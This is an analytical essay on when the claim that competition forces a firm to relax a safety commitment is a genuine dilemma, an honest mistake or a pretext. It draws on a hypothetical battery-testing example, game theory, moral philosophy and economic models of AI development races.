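# Evaluating the argument that competition forces a safety commitment to be relaxed

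## What the argument claims and what it needs to be true

A competitive-necessity argument is the claim that a firm or government must drop, weaken or delay a safeguard because its rivals do not or will not adopt it. A safeguard here is any costly measure that lowers the risk of harm to others, whether the law requires it or someone promised it voluntarily. Banks have made the argument about capital rules, social media companies about protections for teenagers, and AI developers about their own safety policies. The argument is sometimes right, but a firm that has misjudged its rivals, or that wanted to be rid of the safeguard all along, will make it in much the same words.

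In a hypothetical case, two firms, Arden and Brock, make batteries for electric bicycles. Arden holds every batch for three weeks to test it for fire risk, while Brock ships immediately. Arden's chief executive announces that the company must stop testing, because customers will not wait three weeks for a battery they can get from Brock tomorrow.

### Five premises

For this to be a good reason to stop, five things have to be true.

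1. Rivals lack the safeguard, or will drop it. Brock may buy cells that its supplier has already tested, in which case its contracts, certificates or former engineers could show that the premise is false. If the claim is only that Brock will stop testing some day, it is a forecast, and Brock's conduct in earlier price wars is evidence about it.
2. Keeping the safeguard alone costs real ground, meaning customers, investment or staff that the firm could not easily win back. Sales records would refute this if Arden's share held steady after Brock began shipping faster, or if buyers turned out to pay extra for tested batteries.
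3. The lost ground goes to someone who does more harm. Arden's former customers may buy no battery at all, or may go to a third firm that tests more strictly than Arden ever did. Surveys of departing customers and fire records by brand would settle most of it.
4. No milder remedy would do. Arden could test for one week, or test a sample. It could ask for a subsidy, wait for another quarter's sales figures, or press for a common rule, which is a requirement that binds all competitors at once. If Arden never costed these options, or lobbied against the common rule, the premise is in trouble.
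5. Relaxing does not lead rivals to relax further. A record of Brock matching each of Arden's past cuts with one of its own would count heavily against this.

The argument requires that losing customers to less safe competitors would do more harm than dropping the safeguard, which makes the firm's own products more dangerous. Suppose Arden sells 100,000 batteries a year, and tested batteries cause one fire per 100,000 on average while untested ones cause five, whoever makes them. If Arden keeps the test and loses a fifth of its customers to Brock, which doesn't test, Arden's remaining 80,000 batteries cause 0.8 fires a year and the 20,000 that Brock now sells cause one, for a total of 1.8. If Arden drops the test and keeps all its customers, its batteries cause five. Keeping the test is much safer, even though every lost customer switches to a more dangerous product.

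In general, let *k* be the firm's harm per unit with the safeguard and *u* its harm per unit without it. Let *q* be the share of business the firm would lose by keeping the safeguard, *s* the substitution rate (the fraction of that lost business that rivals take over), and *r* the rival's harm per unit. Dropping the safeguard reduces total harm only if *u* < (1 − *q*)*k* + *qsr*. With Arden's numbers, Brock's batteries would have to cause more than 21 fires per 100,000, over four times the rate of Arden's own untested batteries. If half the departing customers bought no battery, the threshold would be 42. The condition is easiest to meet when keeping the safeguard would put Arden out of business and Brock would take every customer. In that case, Brock's batteries would only have to cause more fires per unit than Arden's untested ones.

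The sum leaves out other good that Arden may do with its position, such as research that makes everyone's batteries safer. Arden could fairly include that if it offered an estimate. The sum also leaves out a possible harm. If Brock responds to Arden's move by cutting its factory inspections, fires rise among all of Brock's customers, including the ones it had before.

### Losing money and leaving the world worse off

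Arden's chief executive might mean that Arden would lose money (the self-interested version) or that the world would be worse off if Arden lost to its rivals (the public-interest version). Both versions require that rivals lack the safeguards and that keeping the safeguards puts Arden at a real disadvantage. They also require that no milder remedy is available, because otherwise Arden wouldn't have to give up any safeguard. Both are weaker if rivals respond by relaxing their own safety measures further, because Arden's advantage then disappears. Only the public-interest version requires the lost business to go to a company that does more harm, since Arden would lose just as much money to a competitor with a spotless safety record.

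The self-interested version is a respectable argument, since wages and pensions may be at stake. But it supports a subsidy or a common rule at least as well as it supports dropping the test, and it gives the people who live above the bicycle shop no reason to accept a higher risk of fire. Speakers often switch between the two versions, and asking whether they would still make the argument if the rival were safer helps show which one they are relying on.

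A weaker public claim is that the harm will be the same whoever does it. Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, made this claim about arms exports in July 2002, when he said that if Britain shut down its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". *If I don't do it somebody else will*, on the website Butterflies and Wheels, quotes the remark to introduce a critique of such reasoning. Taken alone, Blair's remark assumes a substitution rate of one and a replacement no worse than Britain. If both assumptions hold, stopping the exports would achieve nothing, but continuing them does not make anyone safer either.

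### Dilemma, mistake and pretext

In a genuine dilemma each party would accept a rule binding everyone, but loses by keeping the safeguard alone. If Arden and Brock would both sign up to a compulsory fire test tomorrow, and neither can afford to be the only one testing, they are in one. The remedy that suits them both is the common rule. (In game theory, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game both fit this description. Deadlock, in which both firms would rather that neither tested, does not.)

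A competitive-necessity argument is an honest mistake when the firm making it is sincere but its factual premises are false. Arden's managers can sincerely hold false beliefs about Brock's test records, customers' habits or what regulators would agree to. They see their own testing bill every month but learn about Brock's practices mostly from rumour and sales staff. They also have some motive to believe the rumours, since the cheaper course looks better if they are true. Both firms can be mistaken about each other at once, each preparing to drop a test that the other meant to keep. Arden may also be right that it can't afford to test alone, but wrong that its customers would be safer buying untested products from Arden than buying from Brock.

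The argument is a pretext if the firm would drop the safeguard even if its rivals were bound to keep it. It can be a pretext even when its premises are true, and false premises alone don't make it one. Brock may really skip the test and Arden may really be losing sales, but Arden's board may have decided two years ago to close the laboratory for other reasons. The relevant evidence is therefore whether the firm asked for a rule binding every firm, what it said in private when a regulator proposed one, and whether it restored the safeguard after its rivals adopted it.

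### How far competition forces conduct

Andrei Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) describes how a firm that holds out alone can lose ground to competitors. It treats ethical conduct as a normal good, something people buy more of as their incomes rise. An owner who dislikes child labour gives up some profit by refusing to hire children. When a rival hires them, its costs fall and market prices follow. The owner's income then shrinks, and so does the owner's willingness to pay to avoid child labour. In the extreme case, an owner who still refuses goes bankrupt. Shleifer sees similar pressure behind corruption, high executive pay, earnings manipulation and universities' commercial ventures, all of which critics tend to blame on greed.

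Corruption is the most instructive of his five cases. When an official takes a bribe to overlook a tariff, the importer's costs fall, so its competitors come under pressure to bribe as well. But when an official demands a bribe for a permit the firm was already entitled to, the firm's costs rise, and it has good reason to complain to the police. Competition between firms therefore spreads only the bribery that saves them money. Similarly, rivals gain no advantage by dropping a safeguard that costs little or that buyers value.

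Shleifer's cases illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how much of the conduct it caused. He is pessimistic about the obvious remedies. Persuasion can work on a company like Nike, whose brand earns it ample profits, but rarely on a firm that is barely surviving, and regulation tends to fail where enforcement is weak. He is optimistic about the long run because he expects competition to make societies richer, and richer societies to pay for better conduct.

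Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, dispute the mechanism. They grant that suppliers have scruples and that buyers may reward suppliers who lack them, because the harm falls on outsiders, because buyers act against their own long-term interest, or because buyers don't know what they are buying. But they find that, under fairly weak conditions, fiercer competition leaves ethical conduct unchanged. When competition is fiercer, a supplier who acts on a scruple loses more customers but less profit on each one, and the two effects cancel.

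A simple model of Arden's test shows how. Arden chooses a price *p* and an amount of testing *a*. Each battery costs *c*(*a*) to make and test. The owner values the lower fire risk at *v*(*a*) per battery sold. The delay from testing bothers the buyer as much as a price increase of *d*(*a*), so the effective price is *P* = *p* + *d*(*a*). The owner's total payoff is [*P* − *d*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) + *v*(*a*)] × *D*(*P*), where *D*(*P*) is the number of batteries sold. For any *P*, the best amount of testing is the one that maximizes *v*(*a*) − *c*(*a*) − *d*(*a*). Competition enters the payoff only through *D*, which does not affect that choice.

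The cancellation depends on Arden being free to cut its price. It fails where a regulator or franchisor fixes prices, or where a scrupulous firm is too close to breaking even to cut its price and so ends up imitating its less scrupulous rivals. Dewatripont and Tirole also find that when prices are fixed and buyers prefer the lower standard, each supplier's lapse strengthens the others' reasons to lapse. This counts against the premise that relaxing will not set off further relaxing. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, adds that even a market of many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specialising in a niche or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response.

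So "our market is fiercely competitive" is weak evidence on its own. Arden would make a stronger case by showing its margins and explaining why it cannot offer a discount to customers who wait.

### When someone else would have done it anyway

If someone else is certain to do the act otherwise, does that excuse doing it? Experiments in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) found that people readily use this replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", at least where no social norm condemns the act. Philosophers have debated it largely through an example from Bernard Williams in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart.

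George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George refuses because he objects to these weapons. The older chemist replies that the work will continue without him, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and will probably advance the research faster. This reply contains every part of the public-interest version of the argument, including a more harmful rival who will act if George does not.

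On a utilitarian view, which judges an act by the total welfare it produces, George should take the job. Williams disagreed. He objected to what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are responsible for the worse outcomes they knowingly decline to prevent, even when those outcomes consist of what somebody else does. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments around which he has built his life. Utilitarianism requires him to set it aside because of another man's plans, and Williams called that an attack on his integrity. He did not think integrity should always prevail. In a companion case, an army captain offers a traveller, Jim, the choice of shooting one captive himself or letting soldiers kill all twenty, and Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right there. But he wrote that if the captain told Jim "you leave me with no alternative",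 the captain would be lying, like most people who use the phrase.

Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, replied that a person who refuses in such cases keeps clean hands while other people suffer the consequences. He argued that someone can discount a moral feeling after reflection without losing their integrity, and that Williams's position relies on a disputed distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Williams replied in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, that a refusal is self-indulgent when the agent cares more about being virtuous than about the people affected, and that a person can refuse without such vanity.

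That seems a fair defence of George, but it is harder to extend to Arden. A company has no life built around a conviction, although the engineer who signs the test reports may have one. Williams treated politics as a separate problem because politicians act for people who expect results from them. A chief executive is in a somewhat similar position.

Glover's treatment of the excuse applies better to companies. He judged acts by their consequences, so he could not dismiss the excuse outright, though he saw that it would cover even a hired killer, since somebody else will always take the job. He also thought it was not enough to ask "what if everyone did that?", because a state that reasons this way might disarm alone and be destroyed. Derek Parfit once thought that people must sometimes consider the effects of what they do together, but he withdrew that claim in a draft, *What We Together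 Do* (1988).

Glover doubted that the difference is nil. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something more useful, and can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. A principled refusal may also shift colleagues' opinions a little. Some of these effects reinforce themselves. Glover called them spirals and compared them to a run on a currency, in which each seller weakens the confidence of the others. Effects too small to notice still count. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager can feel any one bandit's theft, but every villager goes without lunch. He held that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to removing a test when that raises each customer's risk by a few in 100,000.

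The weak point is that little is known about such side effects. Williams complained that utilitarians accept flimsy evidence for them when they support the respectable answer. Glover conceded that for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the balance might favour taking the job. A market leader is better known than that scientist, so its example has a wider influence.

The demand for evidence applies more strongly to the person offering the excuse. Williams stipulated that George's replacement was certain, and he accepted that a more horrible act needs a more probable benefit to justify it. Arden's managers cannot stipulate the outcome, so they would have to find out how many customers Brock would gain and how often Brock's batteries burn.

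A different defence appeals to fairness. Kavka's *When Two 'Wrongs' Make a Right* takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that other people's violations of a moral rule can permit one's own, to avoid an unfair disadvantage, but argues that the conditions for this are quite restricted in business. The complaint of unfairness is most plausible in the circumstances that *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* describes, where compliance is expensive, competition is tight, and rivals break the law with impunity or treat light penalties as a cost of doing business. Arden could then have a just grievance against Brock, and against a regulator that lets Brock get away with it. But the extra risk would fall on the tenants above the bicycle shop, who have done Arden no wrong.

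## Game theory that separates a real dilemma from an excuse

Suppose Arden and Brock each have to decide whether to keep the fire test without seeing the other's decision. Each firm's outcome depends on both decisions, so economists would call the situation a game. A firm's best response is the choice that leaves it best off given what the other firm does. A choice is dominant if it is the best response whatever the other firm does.

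Arden can end up in four positions: both firms keep the test, Arden drops it alone, both drop it, or Arden keeps it alone. If Brock ranks its own positions in the same order, then Arden's ranking, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), is enough to define a game. Four of these rankings matter here.

| Game | Both keep | Drop alone | Both drop | Keep alone | Best response if the rival keeps | Best response if the rival drops |
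|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | Drop | Drop |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Keep | Drop |
| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Drop | Drop |
| Keeping is always best | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Keep | Keep |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm wins customers if it alone skips the safety test on its electric-bicycle batteries. But if both firms skip it, fires damage the reputation of all such batteries, and both end up worse off than if they had kept testing. In the assurance game, shops refuse untested batteries once they can stock enough tested ones, so each firm wants to test if the other does but can't afford to test alone. In deadlock, the test costs more than it earns back, so both firms are better off without it. In the last game, the test saves more in recalls than it costs, so each firm does better by testing even if the other doesn't.

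The rankings describe only what the firms want. The tenants above the bicycle shop aren't players, so a choice can be dominant for Arden and still be bad for them.

### The same words in every game

Arden's chief executive can say "we must drop the test because Brock will" in all four games, but the sentence is literally true only in the assurance game, where Arden does best to keep the test if Brock keeps it and to drop it if Brock drops it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Arden does better by dropping the test whatever Brock does. The executive can still fairly complain that Arden loses by testing alone and would be glad if both firms tested. In deadlock, Arden wants to drop the test for reasons unrelated to Brock's plans. In the fourth game, keeping the test is always best for Arden, so the executive has misjudged the firm's interests.

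A description of a rivalry rarely shows which game the rivals are in. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, had a language model compare 1,612 descriptions of AI risks with six standard games. It judged that 604 of them involved strategic interaction and that these fitted about three games each, on average. The model had been told to be inclusive, which pushes that number up. But when two people read 30 stories written to fit one game each, they agreed on the game in 26 of them. The stories spelled out how each side ranked the outcomes, which a slogan leaves out.

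The same rivalry can also change from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game as the danger grows. An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, models two countries deciding whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, both score zero. If either does, there is a probability *q* that the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both score −*D*. Otherwise the winner scores *W* and the loser scores −*W*. Building alone beats mutual restraint only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*) and an assurance game when it is above. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

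How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect where that line falls, although speakers usually stress it most. It affects only what a country should do if the other one is building. The essay also finds that if winning would help a country more than losing would hurt it, a very low *q* produces deadlock, because both countries would rather gamble on the race than call it off.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply a similar method to the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing assume. They then lower the payoff for racing together, because haste makes loss of control, misuse and preventive war more likely, and the payoff for racing alone, because they doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate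 the others. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the better choice whatever the other side does.

That result is narrow because, in their revised table, racing does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would race. Their better argument is that racing makes the rival more likely to race, so the belief that a race is inevitable becomes self-fulfilling. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that countries speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks are larger, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Calling a rivalry a prisoner's dilemma is therefore a factual claim about what the parties stand to gain and lose.

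### How much trust a firm needs

In the assurance game a firm's best response depends on what it expects its rival to do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an early account of how competition could weaken AI companies' safety work, give a general condition. Let *p* be the probability that the rival keeps the safeguard. Keeping it is worthwhile if

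*p* × (both keep) + (1 − *p*) × (keep alone) > *p* × (drop alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both drop).

If the payoffs measure how much each outcome is worth, and not just its rank, a player in the assurance game keeps the test when *p* is above one half. The value of *p* makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player always drops the test, or in a game where keeping the test is always best.

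Askell and her colleagues derive five ways to make cooperation more likely: raising *p*, or changing any of the four payoffs in the right direction. Suppose the courts made each firm that dropped the test pay damages worth 1.5 points. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm whose rival kept the test would then get 2.5 points for dropping it and 3 for keeping it. If the rival dropped the test, the firm would get 0.5 for dropping it and 1 for keeping it. Both firms would therefore test without any agreement. Askell and her colleagues think the most likely reason that drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market sooner, don't sacrifice safety to compete is that regulation, liability and customers have already made unsafe products expensive to sell.

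They also warn that some situations look like these problems even though cooperating is already in each company's interest. In such cases, correcting the companies' beliefs may be enough.

### Asking about a common rule

Asking a firm "would you drop it even if your rivals kept it?" doesn't distinguish a pretext from a real dilemma, because a truthful firm would say yes in both deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm gets 4 if it alone drops the commitment and 3 if everyone keeps it. If the law bound Brock alone, Arden would take advantage of it, and so would most firms.

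The definition of a pretext, as dropping a safeguard even if rivals were bound to keep it, must therefore refer to a rule that also binds the speaker. Askell and colleagues make the necessary distinction using Heckathorn's terms. People's inclinations are their preferences about their own behaviour, and their regulatory interests are their preferences about the behaviour of others. In a genuine dilemma the two conflict. Arden is inclined to drop the test but has an interest in a rule that would stop everyone from dropping it.

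A better question is whether the firm would accept an enforced common rule, which means comparing "both keep" with "both drop". Another useful question is whether the firm would honour a conditional commitment to keep the safeguard as long as named rivals do, even without enforcement.

| Game | Accepts an enforced common rule? | Honours an unenforced conditional commitment while the rival does? |
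|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes (3 against 2) | Not in a single round (3 against 4) |
| Assurance game | Yes (4 against 2) | Yes (4 against 3) |
| Deadlock | No (2 against 3) | No (2 against 4) |
| Keeping is always best | Yes (4 against 1) | Yes, and needs no condition |

A firm's refusal of every common rule is evidence that it is in deadlock, and if it is, blaming its rivals is a pretext. Breaking a conditional commitment is weaker evidence, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma is also tempted to break one.

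The temptation shrinks when the firms face the same choice repeatedly and each can see what the other did. Suppose Arden and Brock choose every year whether to test, and each will test until the other stops, then never test again. Testing forever gives Arden 3 a year. Cheating gives it 4 once and 2 a year afterwards. If Arden values next year's payoff at *δ* times this year's, it keeps its promise if 3 ≥ 4(1 − *δ*) + 2*δ*, or *δ* ≥ ½. A patient firm in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore keep a conditional commitment, as long as it expects to be caught if it cheats.

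### Good reasons to oppose a particular rule

A firm that opposes one proposed rule may still favour another. Arden might object because the draft covers only domestic manufacturers and its competitor Brock has its factory abroad. The rule would then bind only Arden, which is the situation Arden is complaining about. The draft might also require a three-week wait when a two-day X-ray would find more defects, or be so hard to enforce that only honest firms would obey it.

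Askell and colleagues also warn that regulators may not understand AI well enough to measure its risks, that regulation may be too slow to address fast-moving harms, and that companies can move to countries with looser laws. A bad rule can also increase the danger to the public.

A firm with such an objection can usually say which rule it would accept. If Arden objects to the three-week wait and proposes the X-ray, a regulator can accept the proposal. If Arden then rejects the X-ray too and says no date would work, deadlock becomes more plausible. The regulator should still check whether the objections have merit, because a firm in deadlock can correctly criticize a bad draft.

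Accepting a rule doesn't prove good character either. Arden may back compulsory testing because it already owns a laboratory and a small competitor would have to build one. Companies can also want common rules that hurt the public. Askell and colleagues point out that firms in a price war face a collective action problem. They would all gain by agreeing to stop, and competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements.

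### When rivals can slow down together

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first formal models of competition reducing safety in AI. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity, or dislike of losing to another team, which ranges from 0, for a team that doesn't care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

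When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams, *e* is their enmity, and *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. With *μ* = 1, two teams at full enmity choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Two teams with half the enmity choose the maximum safety level, which removes the risk.

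The teams choose only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival's restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at every moment and ask when they would slow down without a government making them. Each firm's speed ranges from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is less than one.

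There is no danger while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good, whichever is ahead. Firms that race pull further away from the threshold, while firms that pace move along it at speed *g*.

Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profit, and let *h* be the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while the frontier is above the threshold. Take *h* to be constant. If the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and current profit is 1, then

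racing forever is worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *h*), and

pacing forever is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

Racing brings faster growth, but the hazard acts like a higher discount rate because it threatens all future profit. With *r* = 0.2, *α* − *β* = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.02, racing is worth 1/0.12, or 8.33, and pacing is worth 1/0.15, or 6.67. If the hazard is 0.08, the value of racing falls to 1/0.18, or 5.56, while pacing is still worth 6.67. The two are worth the same at a hazard of 0.05.

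A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing its own. Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy with a pacing strategy, in which a firm that is ahead may let the other catch up before both move along the threshold. They find three regions:

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a level start is not.
- If *h* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, inclusive, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
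- If *h* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If the hazard grows as the frontier moves further from safety, the same cut-offs apply to an equivalent constant hazard. In the example, the lower cut-off is 0.05. The upper one requires a value for *α*, and is 0.15 when *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2. A hazard of 0.02 therefore leads only to racing, while a hazard of 0.08 allows either outcome.

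The upper cut-off comes from the leading firm's position. Slowing down does not improve safety if the rival is level and still racing, because the rival then sets the frontier. A leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until the rival catches up, and above the upper cut-off that temporary reduction is worth the lost ground.

In the middle region, whether a firm has to race depends on what it believes about its rival. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a firm slightly ahead. If the rival will always race, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its current profit by slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races. If the rival will pace once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to permanent safety, and both firms end up better off. Two firms could therefore each say truthfully that the other's racing forces them to race, even though both would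 have preferred to pace and could have kept to it.

The payoffs resemble those of the assurance game, but here the firms can respond to each other. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, the firms can sustain permanent pacing if and only if it is worth at least as much as racing. To enforce it, each firm can pace while the other does and threaten to race forever once either stops. A firm's threat to race if its rival races can therefore support a safeguard, provided the firm also intends to pace if its rival does.

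Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.9 in the example, the cut-offs fall to 0.01 and 0.03, and a hazard of 0.02, which previously allowed only racing, now allows either racing or pacing. Patience also helps when the danger grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new system stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time, and that the rival sees it only when it is released. A firm can then build a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle region, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and a period of one year, their formula gives a limit of about 2.2 years at a hazard of 0.08 and about eight months at a hazard of 0.06. Outside evaluators who follow a company's internal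 research could shorten the delay, and a firm that wants mutual restraint would benefit from letting them in.

Armstrong and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, two teams at full enmity with *μ* = 1 face a 50% chance of disaster when they know nobody's skill and 67% when they know everyone's, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety. Information helps Fudenberg and Koh's firms because they can use it to detect a broken promise and respond, which the teams in Armstrong's model can't do. Publishing how close the race is could therefore raise the risk of disaster if competitors have no way to respond to cheating.

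*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players who race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be, because it cancels out when they compare moving first with moving second. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that accumulate for everyone could create the conditions for cooperation. Fear of a catastrophe gives a party reason to wait only if its restraint can lower the danger or persuade a rival to lower it. It gives no reason to wait if the rival will certainly go ahead and cause the same catastrophe.

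The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also agree on where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to pass it, but real firms may disagree. If Arden thinks the hazard is 0.08 and Brock thinks it is 0.02, Brock will think the race is worth running, and reassurance from Arden won't change that. Arden would have to change Brock's estimate or get a rule with penalties.

### What one firm's restraint achieves

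Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the difference between restraint by one company and a common rule. In the model, three AI labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs use half their computing power for capability research and get through this period in 18 months. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen it to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

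Gan's calibration is illustrative. It takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to race at that speed. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, while the 69 months and the 6% are results of the model. If catastrophe at full speed were less likely than about 11.8%, no contest, however strong, would make the labs race that way.

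Two forces make the labs go faster than they would under the common rule. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, and each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. Gan compares these forces by how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the required reduction is 0.25%, which offsets the loss from waiting. A lab that counts only a third of the danger needs three times as much, 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3%.

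The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest before or after making each lab count all the danger it adds. If speed no longer affected who won, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule's result. If each lab already counted all the danger it added, removing the contest would close only the last 39% of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. When Gan sets the risk at full speed to 25%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20% if Gan removes it second, for an average of 44%.

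A company that says competition leaves it no choice is hurrying partly because of the rivalry and partly because other people bear most of the risk it creates. Even if there were no prize for being first, it would still move faster than is best for the labs as a group, and the labs' joint interests leave out much of the harm to the public.

If one lab alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow down too, cutting their research share from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the rule would bring. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and for some prize sizes a small slowdown by one lab would make them speed up.

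Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to pace wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual pacing can hold. The results differ largely because Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't punish a rival for breaking its word. A pledge is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case if rivals can monitor it and respond to violations, but without monitoring it resembles Gan's.

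In Gan's model, safety requirements reduce risk much less if they don't also limit speed. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limits speed. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit. In the model, the accord can lower the risk but doesn't slow the race.

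A common rule requires inspecting labs, because one that secretly breaks the rule gets ahead of those that obey. Companies that agree on how fast to develop their products may also violate competition law, and Gan would separate agreements on research speed from agreements on prices or output. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of slowing AI also fear government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

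### Signals that are expensive to fake

Any firm can say it would welcome a common rule, so a regulator needs to see actions that a firm in a genuine dilemma could accept and a firm using a pretext could not. Economists call these costly signals, a slightly misleading name because a good signal only has to be a burden for a dishonest firm.

Suppose an action lowers Arden's payoff by *c* and raises the probability of an enforced common rule by *x*. If the payoffs again measure value, a rule that replaces "both drop" with "both keep" raises a firm's payoff by 1 in a prisoner's dilemma, so the action is worth taking when *c* is less than *x*. In deadlock, the same rule lowers the firm's payoff by 1, so the action lowers its expected payoff by *c* + *x*. A firm in deadlock will take the action to pretend it is in a prisoner's dilemma only if being believed is worth more than *c* + *x*, perhaps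 because the regulator would then let it relax the safeguard. A speech in favour of some future international agreement has almost no effect on the firm's payoff or the probability of a rule, so both kinds of firm can give it.

Signing a binding contract is more informative. Arden could promise to resume testing on the day Brock signs the same contract, and put down a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks its promise. If Brock never signs, Arden gets its deposit back. If Brock does sign, Arden's payoff rises from 2 to 3 in a prisoner's dilemma but falls from 3 to 2 in deadlock, so Arden would want Brock to sign only if it faced a real dilemma.

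Inspection works in a similar way. A firm that wants mutual restraint has good reason to open its records if its rivals do the same, because it gets proof that they are complying, while a firm that plans to drop the safeguard regardless has something to hide. Arden could also keep its laboratory staffed and its equipment working after suspending the test, an expense that makes sense only if it expects to resume testing. A sincere firm that supports a specific draft law in public loses little by also supporting it in private meetings with legislators, but a firm in deadlock would be helping to pass a law it wants to prevent.

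Askell and colleagues argue that companies in a real dilemma should be willing to spend money on ways to cooperate, up to the amount they would gain from cooperation. They should also pay for credible demonstrations that they intend to cooperate. If a company says its rivals are forcing it to take risks it hates, yet spends nothing on changing the situation, it should explain why.

A small firm close to bankruptcy may face a genuine dilemma and still fail the test because it cannot afford a deposit or an idle laboratory, so a regulator should set the price according to the firm's means. A large firm may pass the test for selfish reasons, if the rule would hurt its competitors more than itself. A firm that is certain Brock will never sign can sign first at no risk, so the contract is most informative when Brock has been offered the same one.

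## Experiments on how people use the excuse that someone else will do it

Arden and Brock assumed the payoffs in their games. In a laboratory, economists can instead pay people real money to do something harmful, and vary whether somebody else could do it in their place. This lets them measure how much the excuse of being replaceable changes what people do.

### Markets where nobody can prevent a trade

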